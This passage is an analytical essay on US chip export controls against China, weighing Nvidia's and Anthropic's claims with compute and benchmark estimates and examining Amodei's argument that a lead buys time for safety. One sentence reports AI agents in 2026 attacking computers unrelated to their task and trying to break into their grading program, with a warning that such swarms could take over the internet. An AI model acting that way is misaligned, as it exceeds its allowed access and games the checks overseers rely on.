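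This time the lobbying had the opposite result. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Mint reported that the White House had signalled support for some of the measures. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, Darrell West of Brookings said Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted the military spending.

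As of 5 December, negotiators had not released the bill's final text. Both chambers must still pass it and the president must sign it. If the chip measures are dropped again, Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, are expected to reintroduce stricter controls next year.

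## Whether the controls have held back Chinese AI

By December 2026 Congress was close to tightening the controls, but Anthropic and Nvidia still disagreed about what the existing controls had achieved. Nvidia believes the controls give Huawei a home market free of American competition, speed up China's efforts to make its own chips and deprive the United States of its influence over Chinese developers. Anthropic believes a shortage of compute is the main thing keeping China behind. Figures on chip production and the quality of Chinese models can be used to test both views.

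### Huawei's protected market

In 2025 Huang warned that Huawei was catching up and that Nvidia could hardly win back developers who left its platforms. In April 2026 he argued on a podcast that China already had enough compute to build frontier AI. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* quotes him as saying that China makes 60 per cent of the world's mainstream chips and asking why it could not "just put 4x, 10x, as many chips together because energy's free".

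ChinaTalk replied that mainstream chips control things like washing machines and car engines, and are no use for training AI. China also makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia does, so it can't make up for lower quality with larger numbers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips would have the processing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's that of 23 million, which puts Huawei's total at just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Huawei would need to make about 39 million of its chips to match Nvidia.

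Anthropic cited similar figures for Huawei's share, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives the same percentages in its high estimate, which assumes that Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Its middle estimate puts Huawei's share at under 3 per cent in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2027, so Anthropic's figures were on the high side.

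The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Huawei has relied on foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. About 240,000 of that year's 1.5 million chips will have Chinese-made HBM, and half will have slower memory instead. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied that year, its output would reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

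Huawei can already sell more chips than it can make, which weakens Huang's argument that it benefits from the extra customers a protected market provides. Higher sales would give Huawei more money to invest, but its suppliers still could not buy the most advanced chipmaking machines.

Some of Huawei's apparent progress relied on foreign manufacturing. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, produced about 3 million dies (the silicon pieces that do a chip's calculations) for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, in breach of the controls. Lennart Heim estimated in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that their combined processing power equaled that of about 1 million Nvidia H100s.

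Nvidia's warning about software has held up better. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (August 2025) reported that DeepSeek had been unable to train a model on Huawei's chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei had sent engineers to help. Within a year Chinese developers were having more success. Meituan, a food delivery company, announced that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) judged the claim plausible and estimated that the run took about 33 days, though LongCat is much less capable than the leading models.

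DeepSeek has also started to serve users with Huawei's chips. In December 2026 it said that the Ascend 950 was handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. In a leaked transcript of a July meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, mentioned an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculated that this many could plausibly handle all of DeepSeek's current demand. Huawei's chips suit this work better than training. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 can replace about three Ascend 950s for answering users, but eight to ten for training a large model.

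Epoch AI thinks the controls could start the cycle that Huang fears. Developers who can't get Nvidia's chips use Huawei's, find faults in its CANN software and help fix them, which makes Huawei's chips more attractive to other developers. CANN is still years behind Nvidia's CUDA, and Chinese developers choose Nvidia when they can. But Huang was probably right that the controls are helping Huawei's software improve, even if Huawei can't make enough chips to benefit fully.

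### China's shortage of compute

Huawei's output understates how much compute China has, because Chinese developers also use American chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that they have access to about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and rented ones abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. It expects 8.8 million in 2027, about 65 per cent of it from American-designed chips. The American advantage therefore depends on what one compares:

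| Comparison | American advantage | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's output and Huawei's in 2026 | About 26 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| Leading American and Chinese AI developers, including rented chips | About 16 to 1 | IFP |
| Largest American data centre and Huawei's Horinger site | About 14 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| The two countries' AI sectors, if Washington tightens the controls | About 11 to 1 | A study cited by Anthropic |
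| AI compute that has ended up in each country since 2022 | About 7 to 1 | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of the world's AI compute since 2022 at 72 per cent and China's at about 10 per cent, a ratio of roughly seven to one. The sixteenfold American advantage matters more in the competition to build the best models, because it compares the companies that train them.

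Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and will have 141,000 by early 2028. The estimate is based on Huawei's sales and on how much power the site could use, which Epoch AI worked out from satellite images of its cooling equipment. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* concludes that China is short of chips, not electricity.

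That is the opposite of Huang's emphasis on cheap energy. But Horinger is only one site, and it is still large enough to train capable models. In theory, 81,000 H100s could repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run in about 34 hours.

Chinese developers themselves complain of a compute shortage. McGuire writes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called compute its biggest constraint, including in a December 2025 technical paper. Anthropic quoted an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

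Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release every six months. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that losing foreign data centres could stretch the gap to a year or more, because capacity in China could not replace them (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). Companies that want more American chips have a reason to exaggerate the shortage, but reassuring investors gives them a reason to play it down, so their complaints are fairly good evidence.

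### How close the models are

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 nearly caught up with the best American models, although China's shortage of compute should have left its models well behind. K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, putting it just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Counterpoint Research, 2026). Fable 5 had come out only 37 days earlier (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Axios' headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), was an understandable exaggeration, as K3 was still slightly behind.

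Stanford University's 2026 AI Index shows an even smaller gap. According to The Next Web (2026), the index has the best American model leading the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent in March. The figure comes from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The American model had 1,503 points and the Chinese one 1,464. The percentage is misleading because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. A 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. Many of the questions Arena's users ask are also too easy to separate the best models.

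By late November the Intelligence Index again showed a wide gap. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had changed its method since K3 scored 57, so that score isn't comparable with the 47. The 18-point gap between the two November scores is meaningful, though some of it comes from new tests on which Chinese models do worse.

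Time is a better measure of the gap than points, because it does not depend on any one test's scale. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests adding about two months, because American companies often hold back their best models for a while, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

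A lead of seven months seems small for companies with 16 times the compute. IFP calculated that this much compute should produce a lead of about 13 months. A rough calculation shows why the expected lead is not longer. The compute in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as useful each year, the effective total grows fifteenfold. A developer with one-sixteenth of the compute would then need

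$$12 \times \frac{\ln 16}{\ln 15} \approx 12.3$$

months to reach the level the leader has today.

By the same arithmetic, an 11-to-1 compute advantage gives a lead of less than 11 months, short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped tighter controls and action against distillation would produce. A two-year lead would require an advantage of about 225 to 1. The lead could be longer if a compute advantage compounds, because a developer with more chips can run more experiments and use more AI to do research, but the seven-month average provides little evidence of that so far.

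### Efficiency, distillation and American chips

Better engineering, which Moonshot credits, may explain why most estimates show six or seven months rather than the 13 that IFP calculated. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token, and the company says changes to the network design made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for K2, the previous generation, according to Tom's Hardware.

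That is a real achievement but not an unusual one, since Moonshot released K3 a year after K2 and algorithms usually improve by about that much in a year. American companies make similar gains, so ChinaTalk doubts that efficiency explains why the gap is small.

Anthropic puts more weight on distillation, which is training a model to imitate a stronger one's answers. This is much cheaper than having the model find good answers by trial and error. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

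In September, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges in suspected distillation campaigns by Chinese developers. ChinaTalk attributes 151 million of them to Alibaba, whose campaign focused on software engineering and other long tasks. NDTV reported that Anthropic also accused Moonshot of sending nearly 300,000 of its own users' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. The Chinese government called the American accusations groundless, and Moonshot has denied that K3's performance came from distillation.

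Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic, which can see the traffic but must infer who is behind the accounts. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. The most useful support comes from a person familiar with Z.AI, another Chinese developer, who told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay its GLM-5.5 model. Safeguards could delay a model only if its developer had been relying on distillation. The anonymous source seems to have had no reason to help Anthropic's case.

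It is harder to know how much distillation helps. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, 200 million exchanges would total 400 billion tokens, less than 3 per cent of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. But developers use distilled data mostly in post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from general text, where a small amount of good data can make a large difference. IFP estimates that distillation cuts the American lead by about 6.5 months, which would explain almost all of the discrepancy. ChinaTalk calls the evidence behind this estimate useful but scarce. It also points out that developers a few months behind save money in other ways, such as buying the same training data later at a much lower price.

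American chips also helped. Cunningham estimates that K3's main training run took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, seven times as many as V3's, assuming K3 was trained on as much text as LongCat. Moonshot therefore still used substantial compute. It rents its computing power and prefers foreign providers, according to Reuters' source. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided roughly a third of China's total compute at the end of 2025.

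Distillation and foreign chips make Anthropic's account plausible but also hard to disprove, because Anthropic can credit the controls if Chinese models fall behind and blame evasion if they keep up. A fair test requires the United States to block the evasion and see whether Chinese models then fall behind.

The Commerce Department's November rule on foreign data centres may provide that test. Some operators that already serve Chinese companies need permission to continue after 17 February 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that measures against distillation would be felt first, in updates to existing models, and that limits on renting computing power would hurt the large training runs behind new flagship models. Reuters' source thought Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to mid-2027.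 If Moonshot keeps to its six-month schedule without foreign chips or distillation, and K4 is close to the best American models, Anthropic will have been wrong about how much compute matters.

### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Chinese developers have less money as well as fewer chips. Chan told a House committee that export controls and limited capital together restricted their compute. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. According to its *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Even without controls, those two companies could not have bought nearly as many chips as Anthropic.

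But the shortage of money may be partly a result of the controls. McGuire writes that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and he thinks this is mainly because the Chinese companies can't get enough chips. A company with fewer chips also has less computing power to sell. Nobody has convincingly separated the effects of the controls from those of the shortage of money.

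The controls have also changed repeatedly and never stopped the supply completely. Chinese companies could buy H800s until late 2023 and H20s until April 2025, while Huawei got its dies from TSMC. Since then, part of the shortage has been Beijing's own choice. McGuire argued in December 2025 that China had almost certainly refused the H20 as a tactic to get better chips. That explanation looks weaker now because Washington approved the better H200 and Beijing discouraged companies from buying that too. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* reports that regulators have also told data centres that receive state money to use only Chinese AI chips. In May 2026 Huang said that Nvidia had "really largely conceded" the Chinese market.

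Chhabra told the Senate in December 2025 that the important question was where the United States would be without the controls. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China. As a rough estimate, if a fifth of the compute Nvidia produces in 2026 went there, China would receive about 4.6 million H100-equivalents in one year, as much as IFP thinks the country has in total. This estimate assumes that Chinese companies could pay and that Beijing would let them buy.

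Even if the estimate is double the true figure, the controls have probably deprived China of a great deal of compute, though they may not have reduced its progress in AI by the same proportion. Heim had expected the controls to limit how widely China could use AI more than how good its best model was. K3 and Moonshot's need for foreign data centres both fit that expectation.

### Amodei's forecasts

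Amodei's January 2025 essay made several predictions that can now be checked, at least provisionally. He was right that Chinese chips would not soon be competitive. Huawei's best chip has become good enough to run models for users, but it still has about half the processing power of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

Amodei was wrong, at least until the summer of 2026, about how soon competing would become too expensive for companies like DeepSeek. Eighteen months after his essay, Moonshot came within a few points of the leaders. The wider gap in November may be the start of what he predicted, but one set of scores isn't enough to tell.

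His limit on smuggling also looks too low. He thought traders would find it hard to hide $10 billion of business. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). At $40,000 for a Blackwell chip with 2.3 times the power of an H100, that would be worth about $11 billion (range $5 billion to $28 billion). Prosecutors have documented only a small part of this, so the estimate could be well off.

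Amodei's claim that well-enforced controls could keep China from getting millions of chips remains untested, because enforcement was poor. China now has the equivalent of several million H100s, counting Chinese-made, legally imported, smuggled and rented chips. But these are spread among many companies, while Amodei was thinking of the millions of chips needed to build one extremely capable system.

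His most important forecast was that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. It had not clearly arrived by early December 2026, but his forecast still had a year left and progress was very fast. The length of software task that models can complete was doubling about every four months, according to scaling01. In May, Anthropic still expected such systems by 2028.

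It is also too early to say whether the world will be "bipolar" or "unipolar" in Amodei's sense. China has obtained some of the chips, and the gap between American and Chinese models has barely changed. In January 2025 Amodei put DeepSeek seven to ten months behind the leading American developers, and most estimates in late 2026 put China's best models six to nine months behind.

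## Whether the position follows from concern about AI safety

People who worry about AI accidents usually worry about races too, because a developer in a hurry has less time to test what it builds. Anthropic worries about both, yet it wants the United States to stay well ahead of China. In February 2025 Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk asked Amodei how he had come to support export controls after years of warnings about racing. Amodei replied that the two "aren't really opposed" and explained how concern about safety could lead to support for chip controls.

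### How a lead could buy time

Amodei first considered a world in which the United States and China have equally good AI at every stage. He argued that AI has so much economic and military value that both would keep developing it, and neither could stop to deal with a danger without falling behind. Opponents of AI safety laws in the United States were already arguing that such laws would let China jump ahead, an argument Amodei called "absolutely correct".

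Amodei wanted the United States to have a large enough lead that it could exercise some caution. With a two-year lead, he said, it could perhaps spend six months making its own systems safe. That would still leave it 18 months ahead. A country can widen its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down. Speeding up leaves less time for safety work, so Amodei wanted to rely on export controls as much as possible, though he expected to need some of both.

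The argument has five premises:

- Powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, because people misuse it or because it acts against its developers' wishes.
- Developers with a close rival cut corners on safety.
- A developer with a large lead can slow down without losing it.
- Export controls can produce a large lead.
- The leader will use its lead for safety.

Amodei said the approach might be futile. He thought that two years was the largest gap anyone could achieve and that even this would require stopping the Chinese government from stealing American models, which he called "quite challenging". The actual gap has averaged about seven months.

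The evidence of danger has grown since the interview. In February 2025 Amodei found the arguments worrying but nowhere near strong enough to make two superpowers pause, and told people who wanted a pause to look for better evidence. In the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet.

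He also said developers would use extra time to study the risks of their models. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, and he compared studying their risks then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought that by 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from the models they had, and that an extra year or two of this work, before models reached critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

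In the November sequel, Amodei argued that stricter chip export controls would help the United States keep its lead and so give companies room to slow down and develop their models more carefully, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the essay. He had made the same argument to ChinaTalk 21 months earlier.

### The argument about authoritarian power

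Anthropic has another argument for the controls, which would hold even if AI never caused an accident. *2028* argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch and punish others, which has limited their reach, and that powerful AI might remove this limit. Anthropic pointed to Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities already combine facial recognition, biometric data and the surveillance of communications. It also expected armed forces to start using new AI capabilities within weeks. If a Chinese developer had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used its ability to find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack against American infrastructure.

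Amodei's remarks suggest that this argument matters more to him than the one about time for safety work. He told ChinaTalk that if China had taken a more liberal path, his view would be "completely different". But a democratic China with equally good AI would still give American developers a reason to hurry, and no shared law would bind the two countries, so if time for safety work were the only concern, controls would be useful against that China too. Amodei could fairly answer that democracies find it easier to trust and inspect one another, so they might agree to slow down together.

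The argument about authoritarian power has also dominated Anthropic's statements to the government. Its April 2025 comment on the Diffusion Rule did not mention AI escaping human control. In his Senate statement that December, Chhabra (2025) described the choice as between "democratic values or authoritarian ones". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a similar change in Washington, where general concern in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI narrowed to concern about China.

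The two arguments lead to different policies. If accidents are the main danger, a lead helps only if the leader uses it for safety work, and a reliable agreement with China to slow down could replace it. If Chinese power is the main danger, each month used for safety work is a loss, and an agreement that left China almost level would be a bad result. Anthropic wants the lead for both purposes, but each month used for testing shortens the lead over China.

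Amodei has tried to reconcile controls with his hope that AI will benefit everyone. He told ChinaTalk that American companies could rent their models to China for work on cancer drugs or energy while blocking requests about weapons. Anthropic has since moved in the opposite direction. It closed its models in September 2025 to companies headquartered in China, and asked the government to consider doing the same for all frontier models. Its reasons, which included distillation and a state-sponsored cyberattack, show how hard it is to share the benefits of AI without the risks.

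### Who would restrain the United States?

The case against authoritarian AI assumes that American AI would be in safer hands. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks why anyone should assume that Americans would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. He sees a contradiction in an essay that warns of AI escaping human control and also counts on it as a source of American strength.

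Amodei can answer that a lead is meant to give developers time to prevent that escape. His answer works only if they have enough time and use it well. It also doesn't address the possibility that the AI obeys its owners and the owners misuse it.

Some critics worry most about the companies, and others about the state. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when Amodei's own company is winning. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who complained that Amodei devotes pages of his sequel to making AI safe and none to restraining the officials who could switch it off.

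Anthropic's main reply is that responsibility for AI should rest with elected governments. Amodei also told ChinaTalk that the plan was to negotiate, from a position of strength, some form of international governance for AI, not to "crush our adversaries". He thought the United States could be generous if it was ahead. Elections and courts restrain American governments more than anything restrains the Chinese Communist Party. But Anthropic also wrote that AI could replace the human enforcers that repression depends on, and it gave no reason why this would be true only in China. Its chip policy contains no safeguard against an American government that misused its lead.

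### Do close rivals cut corners?

Anthropic's *2028* predicted that a neck-and-neck race would pressure companies in both countries to release products faster, without careful testing. Governments might also hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

Anthropic supported its concern by citing the safety record of Chinese developers. As of 2025, only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results, and none had published tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Amodei had told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's model did worse than almost any other Anthropic had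 tested for whether it would give dangerous information about biological weapons.

These figures are good evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, but weak evidence that close competition is the cause. The Chinese companies were behind throughout this period, and may have neglected safety because they had less money or because nobody required it. Controls that keep them behind would not make them more careful, and might make them rush. The figures better support keeping the most capable models away from careless developers, whatever the size of the gap.

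Competition within the United States is a more direct test. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote in his sequel that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic's closest rivals are therefore OpenAI and Google, and chip controls slow neither of them. If close competition leads companies to cut corners, American companies would do so even if China had no chips.

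Amodei had addressed this in the ChinaTalk interview, saying that Congress can bind all American companies with one law, whereas nobody can impose a law on both the United States and China. On this view, controls make it safer to regulate American developers, and regulation then stops those developers from racing one another. The plan is coherent but needs both parts, because chip controls without safety laws would leave the race among American companies much as it is.

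### Slowing down while staying ahead

Several critics saw a contradiction in the September essay. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* criticized the essay for asking the United States to both slow down and widen its lead, but not resolving the tension between the two. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reported that Amodei himself accepted that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows.

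Slowing yourself and slowing a rival are compatible, so there is no contradiction in principle. The difficulty is one of numbers. Suppose the United States leads by L months and delays its own progress by d months, and that a share s of this delay also affects Chinese developers because they learn from American work. The remaining lead is

$$L - (1 - s)\,d$$

If the United States has a seven-month lead and delays by six months while China does not slow down, it keeps one month of that lead. A one-year delay, the low end of what Amodei thought would greatly reduce the risk, would put China five months ahead. If China slowed by half as much as the United States, the United States would still have a one-month lead after the year. For the two to be level, China would have to slow by about 42 per cent as much. With the two-year lead Amodei hoped for, the United States could delay by a year and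 still be a year ahead, even if China did not slow down.

Some of the delay would probably carry over to Chinese developers. ChinaTalk compares these developers, who copy and distil American work, to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader, and estimates that they would be about twice as far behind without this advantage. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might not change much.

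But Amodei wants to slow the development of new models, and holding back a finished one does not do that. ChinaTalk expects that the United States would lose a good part of its lead, though probably not all of it, if it limited developers' compute or their use of AI for AI research.

If Amodei's campaign against distillation succeeded, Chinese developers would fall further behind, but they would also depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow them less. Chip controls fit better with a slowdown because they hold China back whether or not its developers copy American models.

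Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, offers a more optimistic argument. He puts the American advantage in compute at nine to one and considers it more important than a few months' lead in research. As AI does more of the research, the country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. It can also use more AI in its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces. A country with that advantage could lose some time and make it up later. One objection he considers is that the export controls might fail while the United States was slowing down.

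80,000 Hours, which advises people who want to work on problems such as AI risk, reaches a similar conclusion in *China's AI runs on American chips*. The piece responds to David Sacks's remark that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and so "every month counts". It argues that China could not keep up without American help. If that is right, the United States has more room to slow down than Sacks thought, provided it stops helping China.

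These writers support the link Amodei makes between controls and caution, but they don't show that the current lead is long enough to allow the year or two he wants.

### Would the leader use the time?

A lead gives a country the option to slow down, but the country may prefer to keep or extend its lead. In September 2026 President Trump responded to calls for a slowdown by saying the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". His reasoning would apply equally to a two-year lead.

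Some evidence supports the other side. Later that month the White House and leading AI companies agreed on voluntary commitments, which Amodei said included steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China, compared with the quarter Amodei had proposed using in his 2025 example.

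The delay was a sacrifice, but it was one company's decision. Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November. With such competition, a careful company can lose its lead without slowing the country as a whole much.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, makes a related criticism in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Amodei says Anthropic leads a "race to the top", in which it shows that safe practices are possible and its competitors copy them. Mowshowitz replies that this also encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low to make the tradeoff worthwhile. Amodei admits in his essay that being ahead "accelerates the field", but he thinks Anthropic's record justifies its strategy and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead.

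Mowshowitz nevertheless agrees with Amodei about China. He accepts that the United States has ways to restrain China other than racing, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He also supports MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security, the three chip bills Amodei endorses in the sequel, based on what he knows of them. His doubts are about what American companies would do with the lead.

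Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, doubts that Anthropic will help pass the laws its plan requires. He liked the sequel, but said the company had so far supported only one federal bill, which was weak and contained none of the sensible measures in the essay. Amodei has promised to make stronger legislation one of his top priorities. If Bullock is right, Anthropic has put more effort into creating the lead than into making sure that anybody uses it for safety.

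### From a decisive advantage to no finish line

The way a country describes a race can affect how recklessly its competitors run. A developer gains by skipping safety work when

$$\Delta w \times V > \Delta a \times C$$

Here Δw is the extra chance of winning, V the value of winning rather than losing, Δa the extra chance of a catastrophe and C the harm it would do. If skipping the work adds 20 percentage points to the chance of winning and five to the chance of a catastrophe, skipping it is worthwhile unless C is more than four times V. Both sides will accept more danger if they think they would gain more by winning.

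Anthropic's April 2025 comment predicted a "decisive strategic advantage" for the first country to build powerful AI. Its May 2026 paper, *2028*, instead described a competition with no end point. If both governments believed the later account, they would have less reason to take risks to be first.

Anthropic did not fully abandon its earlier expectation of a decisive victory. The same paper says that an advantage in compute compounds into a "durable lead in AI itself" and calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity". In November Amodei wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which again implies that one side can win. Anthropic asked for tighter controls both when it expected a decisive victory and when it expected an endless contest.

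The safety argument is also harder to make if the contest has no end point. If one particular system would settle everything, the leader could save its lead and use it to slow down just before building that system. In a continuing contest, each new generation of models needs its own testing, so the leader has to rebuild its lead every time it uses part of it.

The New Indian Express discusses a mathematical model of such races from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. The model has two competitors and depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. It produces four outcomes:

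| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat |
| Preemption | Both race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses while the one behind sprints to catch up |

In the newspaper's view, Amodei assumes the last of these in his essay and hopes to prevent the sprint by cutting off China's chips. It reports that the sprint in the model ends when the country behind comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. Persuading China of the danger may therefore achieve more than holding it back. But the model also depends on the gap between the two countries, which chip controls are meant to widen, so the controls should still matter. The model's clearest lesson is that the larger both sides believe the winner's advantage to be, the less room they have for an agreement.

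Other critics blame the industry for exaggerating the race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American companies have used fear of China to win contracts and avoid regulation, and that this has undermined international cooperation. It quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America as saying that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of promoting an AI cold war while denying it, and notes that he told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China".

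Many of the companies Transformer describes cited China to argue against safety rules, whereas Amodei cites it to argue for chip controls, which he thinks would let the United States adopt such rules without falling behind. But he can't control how others use the argument. Once he has told politicians that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, they may conclude, as Trump did, that the United States should not slow down.

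### Would the controls prevent an agreement with China?

Amodei's September essay proposed coordination with China at four levels, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause. It also proposed measures he believed would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". The Chinese response focused on this combination.

China's foreign ministry called Amodei's warnings fearmongering and said that all parties should work together. The state press was harsher. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who called it contradictory to say that a global slowdown needs China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) reported that a Global Times editorial accused Amodei of wanting to strangle Chinese AI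 before negotiating a slowdown.

That is hostile but close to Anthropic's position. Anthropic wrote in May that productive talks on safety are most likely when the United States has a large advantage. Amodei had given his reasons to ChinaTalk. He doubted that China would agree to much, understood that American officials had found little interest there in talks on AI safety, and guessed that treaties might make things 10 per cent safer. He thought this gain was worth having, but that only strong evidence of a danger to every country would produce a larger one.

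The editorial also made a safety argument. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quoted its claim that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". The claim has some merit, because developers cut off from foreign safety research may repeat other people's mistakes. But chip controls do not stop anyone from reading published research, and Amodei said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

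Lizzi Lee, who studies China at the Asia Society Policy Institute, asked: if the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" The Korea Times also quoted her as saying that each country wants to prevent the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it. On the weekend the essay appeared, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten China's political system, and he cited the capabilities of American companies including Anthropic. His warning mirrors Anthropic's fear of Chinese AI. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which measures one country considers defensive look like aggression to another, which responds in kind.

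The evidence on whether controls prevent cooperation is mixed. Later in September, around President Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House took steps to set up its hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so China was willing to cooperate a little despite the controls. But a hotline puts neither side at a competitive disadvantage, and the administration had by then loosened its rules on chip sales. Nobody yet knows whether China would accept a limit on its progress, with or without American chips.

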